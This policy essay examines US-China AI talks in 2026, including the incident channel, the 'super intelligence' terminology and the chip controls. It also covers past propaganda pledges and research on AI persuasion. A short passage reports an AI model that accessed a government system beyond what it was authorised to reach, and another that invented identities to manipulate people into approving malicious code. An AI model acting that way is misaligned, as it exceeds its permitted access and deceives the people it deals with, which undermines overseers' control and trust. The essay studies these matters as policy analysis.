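The police raids on the Dubai scam centres targeted fraud in general, but presidents and ministers discussed the dangers of AI itself at three summits in 2026. These discussions are the most direct evidence on whether such dangers bring the United States and China together, although the two governments have published only a few sentences about the talks.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

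The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted toward politics and trade. The Chinese delegates complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas the United States wanted to manage particular risks.

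That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it to the public. Before President Donald Trump flew to Beijing in May, Treasury officials said that he and Xi would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", as Hass and Chan recount in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold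 of these models".

China's confirmation was vaguer. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue and spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. He did not mention criminals, terrorists or any other non-state actor.

Officials held a first round of talks in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. By then Xi's language was closer to the American theme. He told Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

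The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account does not mention such an agreement. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

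### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue, due in November, took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but "we don't have anything to announce" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date, and on 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for that month. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

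The two governments described the September agreement differently, which makes it harder to tell whether they kept their promise. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government promised it "in November". The technical conversations that Rubio mentioned could satisfy the American version, but they could satisfy the Chinese one only if some of them took place in November. The dialogue has produced no published test, definition or procedure. Its only visible product that month was the understanding on military AI, which only one of the two governments has described.

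### "Super intelligence" and AI

The two texts also use different terms for the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the channel is for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to AI in both cases. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and prefers "super intelligence" as a name for the whole technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government kept the old one.

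The difference is harmless as long as American officials treat the terms as synonyms. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for future systems that far surpass people at almost everything. A later administration could adopt this meaning and argue that the channel covers only extremely advanced models. If a gang then carried out an attack with a cheap open-weight model, Beijing would count it as an incident but Washington would not. The United States and Cuba had a similar problem in 1976, when they disagreed about which boats their hijacking agreement covered.

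### How far the cooperation goes

On the scale from parallel action to binding rules, the results so far are low.

| Result | Place on the scale |
|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | An exchange of positions, with little technical information |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Parallel action |
| Agreement to talk, May 2026 | A promise of later cooperation |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange of information, if the two sides start to share testing methods |
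| Incident channel, September 2026 | Deconfliction, once it works |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Parallel action, by the American account |

MacCarthy and Schonander explain why the 2024 nuclear statement ranks so low. Each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other decided. They negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The military understanding of 2026 covers more weapons, but neither government has offered the other a way to check that a human made a decision.

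The incident channel could achieve more than the statements because it could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. For example, a Chinese company's AI agent might break into an American electricity network during a test that went wrong. A prompt message from Beijing could prevent American officials from taking the break-in for an attack, much as warships off Somalia avoided collisions by announcing their patrols.

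### What the channel lacks

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The governments may have settled some of these questions in private.

The channel is much less precisely defined than the Cold War "red telephone" to which journalists have compared it. The Soviet-American agreement of 1963 provided for teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages are harder to misunderstand, and specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A 1971 agreement listed events that each side had to report, such as an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

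A simple calculation shows why staffing and follow-up matter. Suppose American officials find a Chinese-made agent in the electricity network and think there is a 30 per cent chance that the Chinese state sent it deliberately. After a real accident, Beijing sends an alert 90 per cent of the time. After a deliberate attack, it sends a false alert 30 per cent of the time. If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

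(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125

or about one in eight. If no alert arrives, the chance rises to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75

Once a channel exists, a government that stays silent therefore looks guilty. If nobody is on duty in Beijing that night, or if Chinese officials think the incident too small to report, the channel could make a crisis worse. An alert is also worthless if an attacker is as likely to send one as an honest government, since the chance then stays at 30 per cent. For the alert to be believed, the sender would have to include evidence that is hard to fake, such as the company's records of the test.

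China's past conduct gives some reason to worry that it would not answer a call in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American officers tend to see a crisis line as a safety device, while Chinese officials have often treated answering it as a favour the other side must earn.

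### What brought the governments to the table

Timing is the best evidence that a shared danger led to the talks. The governments had held no official dialogue on AI for nearly two years, then agreed to start one about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. More incidents followed. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise, though the company found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

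These incidents only loosely fit the definition of a shared domestic threat. Both involved American companies' models acting on their own rather than criminals, and neither harmed anyone in China. They showed what might happen in either country, but that possibility was less pressing than the actual hijackings that pushed Cuba and the United States to an agreement. Both governments also played down the danger in public. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and China's leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Leaders can say such things while worrying in private, but these statements make it harder to conclude that the danger motivated them.

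The trade truce explains more about how the talks began. Bessent, who led the trade negotiations, also prepared the AI agreement. China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing wanted the truce to continue for reasons unrelated to AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, describes a Chinese government that faced economic trouble at home and hoped to avoid new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue was an easy way to keep relations calm.

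The presidents also needed something to announce, since they had planned four meetings in one year. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible "deliverable" for Shenzhen. Chan thought Xi wanted to present China as a leader in setting global rules for AI, and a dialogue between equals helps with that. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead.

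Each side could also hope to learn about the other. Chan notes that China closely watches how the American military uses AI in current wars. A Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Talks about how Americans test such a model might reveal a little of what direct access would have shown. American officials would like to know more about how China's government supervises its own laboratories. This curiosity can start a dialogue even without a common danger, but it also gives each side a reason to seek more information than it shares.

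The Geneva talks of 2024 grew out of a summit, without a model like Mythos to prompt them, so better relations can be enough to produce a meeting. But the truce of October 2025 lasted six months without producing an AI dialogue. That suggests the truce was not enough by itself, although the presidents did not meet in those months and so had no occasion to announce a dialogue. Most likely, fear of powerful models put AI on the agenda, and the summits determined when the governments acted on it. Researchers on disaster diplomacy found the same pattern after earthquakes, which sped up contacts that had already begun.

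### New chip controls in the week of the summit

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best China could buy under licence. He said Chinese firms were ordering few of them because China wanted to develop its own.

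The chip controls give China a reason to doubt American motives in the dialogue. If Washington proposes that both countries hold back a dangerous model until they have tested it, Chinese officials may suspect another attempt to slow China down. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want to keep chips out of the talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tighter controls but thinks they do not rule out cooperation on safety. That may be true for the country that imposes the controls, but China has less reason to keep the subjects apart, because offering or withholding talks is one of its few ways to influence American chip policy. It used talks on fentanyl as leverage in 2022.

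After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In May he had described the danger as non-state actors who might obtain AI from either country, but by November he was tracing part of it to China. He is largely right on the facts, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and hackers do use cheap open models. But the shift points to a deeper difficulty, because a government that sees its rival as the source of a danger has less reason to treat that danger as shared. The United States and China made the same shift over COVID-19 in early 2020.

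American policy on Mythos shows how much distrust limits the response to a danger that both countries recognise. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help organisations find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them with models like Mythos. It grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. The US government later restricted Mythos 5, a successor, to approved American users. Giving Chinese banks the same help would protect them from criminals but also put a powerful hacking tool within reach of Chinese intelligence. Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour the dialogue, think access to American models should stay off the agenda.

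### What rivals can safely share

Most proposals for the dialogue are modest for this reason. Chan suggests non-binding guidelines for releasing advanced models, including common definitions of high-risk uses. He also wants the two sides to exchange limited information about attempts to misuse AI, such as the prompts offenders use and patterns in their behaviour. His third proposal, an emergency line, is the one the governments have adopted in principle.

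MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange without bargaining, starting with a short list of problems that includes hacking, weapons and serious errors in critical infrastructure. Others want more than an exchange. McGuire hopes for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI and milder ones on American AI, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests defining "red lines" on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas require more trust than the two countries have.

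Nuclear history suggests which proposals are realistic. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), his study of American nuclear safety assistance to rivals, Jeffrey Ding explained why sharing complex technologies requires more trust than sharing simple ones. An engineer can explain a simple device in a document or a speech, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, so specialists from both sides have to work together for a long time. The more closely they work, the more each side learns about the other's weapons.

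American officials described the early locks on nuclear weapons to Moscow, but later locks were part of a warhead's inner design, so explaining them fully would have shown a rival how the warhead worked. American and Russian weapons scientists cooperated on a harder task, guarding and counting nuclear material, but only in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, and through years of visits to each other's laboratories. A smaller programme with Chinese laboratories ended at about the time a US congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

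By Ding's reasoning, the two countries can most easily agree on a definition of a serious incident, because it reveals almost nothing. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is much harder, because a good test must draw out a model's best performance with the right instructions, tools and number of attempts. Specialists who explained how to do this would help the rival get the most out of a hacking model, and might reveal how strong their own country's models are.

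Safety knowledge is easier to share for AI than for nuclear weapons because researchers in both countries already publish much of the basic work. But an even exchange is harder, because Americans can download and test the leading Chinese open-weight models without permission, while the strongest American models are closed. China would therefore probably learn more from an exchange about unreleased models, and American officials who worry about relative gains would have a reason to say little.

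### What would show that the dialogue is durable

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that talks between the two countries last when they meet regularly, stay narrow and benefit both sides. They propose a permanent body that would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for alerts and review incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. China cancelled those talks in August 2022 over Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. A dialogue that stops in each crisis may still be useful, but it is unavailable when the risk of misunderstanding is greatest.

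The AI dialogue has not yet faced a serious crisis. The chip controls were a mild test, and Xi still called for coordination on AI three days after their announcement. A harder test may come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami and will have to decide what happens to the tariff truce. If the truce fails and the technical officials keep meeting, that would show that the dialogue does not depend on trade alone.

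Using the channel would be better evidence of cooperation than holding more meetings. If a government reported an embarrassing accident by one of its companies during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, it would be giving up some prestige for safety. It would also be significant if a laboratory in one country changed how it tests a model because of something its government had learned from the other. Outsiders may never hear of either, since both governments would have reasons to keep it quiet.

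There is little sign of spillover yet. The understanding on military AI might count, but Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons before the current dialogue began. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They announced this together with the AI channel, so one can hardly have caused the other.

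## AI-generated disinformation and earlier pledges to stop hostile propaganda

Xi Jinping's proposal that China and the United States jointly guard against malicious uses of AI could cover disinformation as well as crime. But disinformation is harder than crime to treat as a shared danger, because the rival government is sometimes its source.

### Three kinds of disinformation

Rival powers run propaganda operations against each other. In June 2025 OpenAI described ten groups that had misused its models, four of them probably Chinese. One of those four used the models to write social media posts and then replies to them, to make it look as if the posts had started a discussion. The United States has run propaganda operations too. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's COVID-19 vaccine, when the Philippines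 had few other vaccines.

Other people invent news to earn money or to help their side in domestic politics. In May 2023, police in China's Gansu province announced the arrest of a man who had used ChatGPT to write about a train crash that never happened. He had posted the story through more than twenty accounts to earn money from the traffic. Later that month, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices.

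Governments also use the word "disinformation" for statements they merely dislike. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, and accused him of spreading false rumours. The illness was COVID-19, and he died of it the following month.

Only hoaxes made for profit or domestic politics fit the definition of a shared domestic threat, and each government can usually deal with its own hoaxers. A false report of a train crash in Gansu does no harm in Ohio. Domestic hoaxes and foreign propaganda also mix, since a foreign operator may repeat a rumour that began locally. A government can then blame its rival for an argument among its own citizens.

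### Why Russia and China speak of "information security"

American officials usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers what people read and watch. Russia first raised information security at the United Nations in 1998. In 2009 Russia, China and four Central Asian states signed an agreement that listed, among the main threats, information harmful to another state's political system or to its spiritual and cultural life. In 2011 and again in 2015, Russia and China proposed a code of conduct on similar lines for all UN members.

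Their argument has some merit, since a rumour can start a riot without damaging any computers. But under their definition, a true report can be as threatening as a false one. In 2012 China blocked the website of The New York Times after it reported on the wealth of the prime minister's family. If Washington had accepted a duty to prevent harmful information from reaching China, Beijing could have asked it to stop such reporting.

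An American government could not have agreed. The constitution protects most speech, including many lies, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having earned a military medal. Since 2025 the Trump administration has also treated official work against disinformation as a danger to free speech. It closed the State Department office that tracked foreign campaigns and disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. Chinese officials who wanted to work with Americans on the subject would find few counterparts.

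### What AI adds

AI is very good at persuading people who have agreed to a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with either an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The models still moved participants' opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

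The models' advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. In a separate test, a model and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised giving by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

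Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants were also paid, and they talked for a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would talk that long with a stranger who wanted to change their politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

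| Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to attempt it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for conversation, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. But even if the whole effect fell on the 60 per cent who did see it, the effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

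Neither experiment copied a foreign campaign, which would use fake people on social media rather than a helpful assistant. The results suggest that such a campaign would find it harder to start conversations than to persuade people once they were talking. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over to the real world. Domestic groups may be best placed to start conversations about politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A government can hardly ask a rival to help stop its own country's parties from doing this. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that conversations with seven models outperformed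 standard campaign advertisements.

The developers' reports support the cautious reading. In 2025 OpenAI saw little sign that AI had won state-linked operations a larger audience, though it made their work cheaper. One Chinese group used ChatGPT to write its internal performance reviews. Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts and decide when each should comment or share a post. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests indicated that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The reports don't cover operators who run open-weight models on their own computers, because developers can't see that use.

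Developers can reduce the danger without a treaty. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. On average, the models could raise belief as well as lower it. An instruction to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. A state that trains its own model can leave out such limits, so the limits do more to stop hoaxers and small groups than to stop a rival state.

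### The Roosevelt-Litvinov pledge

Rival powers have promised several times to stop spreading propaganda in each other's countries. The United States refused to recognise the Soviet government for sixteen years, partly because Moscow hosted the Communist International (Comintern), which directed communist parties abroad and called for revolution. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted trade and a counterweight to Japan, so in October 1933 he invited the Soviet government to send a representative for talks. The foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, arrived in Washington in November.

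In *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (Roosevelt and Litvinov, 1933), the Soviet Union promised to stay out of American internal affairs and to keep its officials, and any organisation it paid or controlled, from spreading propaganda for the violent overthrow of the American order. It also promised not to allow any group with that aim on its territory. Roosevelt promised the same in return, but only "within the limits of the powers conferred by the Constitution", so he could not silence private Americans who attacked communism.

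Moscow broke the pledge within weeks. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull listed the breaches in an August 1934 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*. Hull wrote that the Comintern's executive had met in Moscow in December 1933, with American communists present, and adopted a programme that its American branch had to follow. The next month, the executive had urged the American party's newspaper by radio to become an organiser of the workers' struggle.

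As the Comintern prepared a world congress for the summer of 1935, the American ambassador, William Bullitt, warned Litvinov of the consequences. According to *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, Litvinov grinned broadly and said that he knew nothing about a congress and that Stalin knew no more than he did. The congress met from 25 July to 20 August, and American communists spoke about their part in strikes at home. On 25 August Bullitt delivered a protest that threatened "the most serious consequences". Before reading it, the Soviet official who received it told him that the Soviet government would reject it (Bullitt, 1935).

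The Soviet government formally replied that it had never taken on any obligations about the Comintern. Hull answered that the pledge plainly covered any group on Soviet soil. He did so in a press statement rather than a second note, to avoid worsening the quarrel, and the United States kept its embassy open.

Other countries had made similar bargains and had similar trouble. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), a German legal survey, compares the promises the Soviets made to Italy, Latvia, Britain, Japan and the United States. Britain first protested six months after its March 1921 agreement. Litvinov replied that Moscow was no more responsible for the Comintern than Belgium was for the socialist International in Brussels, which had a Belgian minister on its executive. The British pointed out that the Comintern's executive included Lenin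 and Trotsky. In 1924 Britain protested again, over a letter in which the Comintern's head, Grigory Zinoviev, appeared to urge British communists to prepare for revolt. Historians now think the letter was a forgery. A pledge against propaganda can therefore lead to false accusations as well as breaches.

The pledge failed because it asked the Soviet leaders to give up something they valued. Bullitt told the US State Department that every Soviet leader he had met believed world revolution was necessary. The Comintern also let them deny responsibility, as contractors and volunteer hackers let governments do today. Stalin dissolved it only in 1943, when he needed American and British help against Germany.

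### The 1936 convention on broadcasting

The League of Nations tried to restrain propaganda by treaty. In September 1936, 28 countries signed its *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), whose terms would suit a modern agreement on deepfakes. Members had to stop broadcasts that incited people in another member country to disorder or war. They had to stop harmful statements "the incorrectness of which is or ought to be known" to those responsible, and correct harmful errors as soon as possible. In a crisis, stations were to check their reports on international relations especially carefully. An arbitrator or court could settle disputes.

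The treaty took effect in April 1938, but the governments whose broadcasts caused the most alarm stayed out. Germany and Italy never signed, and neither did the United States or Japan (Hansard, 1938). Italy had played a prominent part in the conference until it withdrew its delegation (Poverty Bay Herald, *Influence of Radio*, 1936). The Soviet Union signed but had not ratified the treaty by May 1938 (Hansard, 1938). The Second World War began the next year, so the treaty never restrained the states most likely to break it.

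Moscow finally ratified the broadcasting treaty in the 1980s, and Russia is still a member. Several Soviet allies joined soon after Moscow did. The UN Treaty Collection shows that the Soviet Union refused to let a court hear disputes without its consent. Moscow also kept the right to take any measures to protect its interests, which could include jamming foreign stations. The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain all gave notice to leave between 1982 and 1985. France explained that its new broadcasting law was incompatible with the treaty. The others may have feared that a rule against false broadcasts would serve mainly as an excuse to jam true ones.

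### The story that America made AIDS

The Soviet ratification took effect in 1983. That July, *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB used for disinformation, printed an anonymous letter claiming that American military scientists had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. The story was then hardly used for two years.

The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* publishes documents that show how it returned. On 7 September 1985 the KGB told Bulgaria's secret service that it was working to convince people abroad that AIDS came from a secret American weapons experiment, and asked for help. The accusation also drew attention away from the Soviet Union's own secret biological weapons. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, joined in under the code name "Denver". Its stated aims in one plan were to strengthen hostility to the United States and start political quarrels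 there.

The campaign drew on Jakob Segal, a retired East German biologist who argued that the virus was artificial. He always said he had begun this work on his own, and it is unclear from surviving files how far the Stasi influenced him. A pamphlet with his argument reached delegates at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare in 1986. That October the *Sunday Express*, a London newspaper, repeated the claim. The Los Angeles Times (1987) called this the campaign's big break. On 31 October *Pravda*, the Soviet party's newspaper, printed a cartoon about the Pentagon's "AIDS specialists", which later appeared on the cover of the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987). By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries.

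Soviet virologists knew the claim was false. Viktor Zhdanov, who in 1958 had proposed eradicating smallpox, called it ridiculous when a journalist asked him about it at a 1986 conference in Paris, but the campaign continued.

American diplomats complained repeatedly, with little effect. In 1987 the surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, told Soviet health officials that the two countries could not work together on AIDS while the story continued. That July, the CIA's *The Continuing Soviet Disinformation Blitz* (1987) noted that such allegations were still appearing despite Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. Two days later Charles Wick, the head of the American information agency, proposed to the White House that the United States raise disinformation in talks between the foreign ministers and hold back some scientific and medical exchanges until Moscow curtailed it (Wick, 1987, *Shultz-Shevardnadze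 Talks/Soviet Disinformation*).

Secretary of State George Shultz met Gorbachev in Moscow on 23 October. According to Atlas, in *‘Dirty tricks’ fire upsets Soviets*, Gorbachev angrily pulled out a marked-up copy of the State Department's report on Soviet disinformation. Shultz told him the AIDS story was false and harmful. A week later, two senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Roald Sagdeev and Vitaly Goldansky, disowned the story in the government newspaper *Izvestia*. Soviet officials then distanced themselves from it too, and in December Gorbachev told Wick in Washington that there would be no more disinformation.

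The story faded gradually from Soviet media over the following months. A US State Department cable describes Soviet outlets that still made the charge, including one that now rejected Segal. It also mentions a related story in India about American weapons aimed at particular races. In 1992 Russian intelligence acknowledged the KGB's role.

### Why the pressure worked

By 1987 Moscow needed the cooperation on AIDS that the Americans were threatening to withhold. In 1985 it had treated AIDS as a Western disease, but two years later Soviet doctors were finding the virus among their own citizens and wanted American research. Suppose the AIDS story was worth 3 units a year to Moscow as propaganda, while cooperation was worth 1 in 1985 and 4 in 1987. The same threat would then have failed in 1985 and succeeded in 1987.

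In this case a shared danger helped to end a hostile act, as functionalists would hope. The 1972 health agreement gave the Americans something to withhold and gave Soviet scientists a reason to object to the lie. But the agreement had not prevented the campaign.

The wider thaw could also explain the disavowal. Gorbachev wanted the West's trust and the treaty on medium-range missiles that he signed that December. The disavowal came a week after Shultz confronted him and six weeks before the summit, so nobody can separate the effect of the medical threat from that of the diplomatic one. Koop's warning would probably not have worked in 1983, when relations were at their worst.

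Two features of the case made success easier. The Americans asked Moscow to stop one story and could check the newspapers for it each morning, whereas the 1933 pledge covered every kind of agitation. The Soviet government also controlled the newspapers and agencies that printed the story. A government that instead hires private firms to post through thousands of accounts can deny having any propaganda to stop.

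The success did not extend to other propaganda. In a later review, the CIA judged that money troubles had not yet much affected Moscow's influence operations, and the AIDS story kept circulating after the Soviet Union collapsed. Historians at the Wilson Center cite research linking belief in AIDS conspiracies to risky sex and failure to take treatment. Russian outlets adapted the story to Ebola in 2014, and Chinese officials demanded an investigation of Fort Detrick during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, Kramer sees a close resemblance between the two periods, since in both, authoritarian governments used fear of a disease to direct suspicion at the United States.

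### Putin's offer of 2020

On 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before an American presidential election, Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States promise not to interfere in each other's elections. He called for "exchanging guarantees of non-interference" in each other's internal affairs, including by digital means (The Washington Times, 2020). TASS reported that he also wanted to resume regular talks between officials and keep existing communication channels working. He proposed an agreement on preventing incidents in the "information space", modelled on the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea (TASS, *Putin*). He also invited all countries to promise not to strike first by digital means (The Moscow Times, 2020).

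American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump, and VOA's *Putin Offers U.S. a 'Reset' on Cybersecurity* called Putin's offer misleading because Russia was interfering again. In October the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers with hacking, and a senior Justice Department official dismissed the offer as cheap propaganda. The two governments never negotiated over it.

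The offer would also have bound the two countries unequally. Russia could have claimed that American broadcasts in Russian and grants to Russian election monitors were interference in its internal affairs. The United States would have had to give up activities it carried out openly, while Russia gave up operations it denied. Russia's complaint had some basis, because some American support for opposition groups during the Cold War was covert. But the United States had no way to check whether Russia was complying.

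A simple inequality shows why checking matters. Let g be what a government gains from a secret operation, L what it loses if the rival proves the breach and ends the deal, and p the chance of proof. Cheating pays if

g > p × L

If g is 2 and L is 10, cheating is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.2. Hijacking was easy to police because a stolen airliner on the runway in Havana put p close to 1. Proving who is behind an anonymous account is much harder, and AI may make it harder still by removing the language mistakes that once gave foreign writers away. But operators who use a commercial model leave records with its developer, as OpenAI's reports show.

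The 1972 model that Putin chose worked partly because neither navy wanted a collision and both captains could see the other ship. Those conditions don't carry over well to election interference, which is deliberate and works best when the victim does not notice it.

### Where the rivals' interests meet

Most disinformation fails the conditions that helped rivals cooperate in the past, but the prospects are better for two narrow problems.

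| Condition | Influence operations | Deepfakes used in fraud | False alarms in a military crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rivals suffer equally | No, China blocks most foreign platforms | Roughly | Yes |
| Neither profits from it | No | Mostly | Yes, unless one wants the crisis to grow |
| They agree on who is at fault | No | Yes | Not needed to correct the error |
| Joint action reveals few secrets | No, proof may expose spies | Yes | Yes |
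| They can work through a third party | Barely | Yes | Possibly, but direct contact is faster |
| Other disputes cannot interrupt the work | No | No | No |

Fraudsters who use deepfakes want money and don't care about either country's politics. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of his colleagues. Investigators in both countries could exchange samples of such videos and ways to detect them without agreeing on which political claims are true. This work belongs under police cooperation on fraud, because calling it a campaign against disinformation would raise the dispute over censorship.

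False alarms can be dangerous even without AI. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. A better fake of an American or Chinese commander, released during a confrontation near Taiwan, might convince the other side for a few critical minutes.

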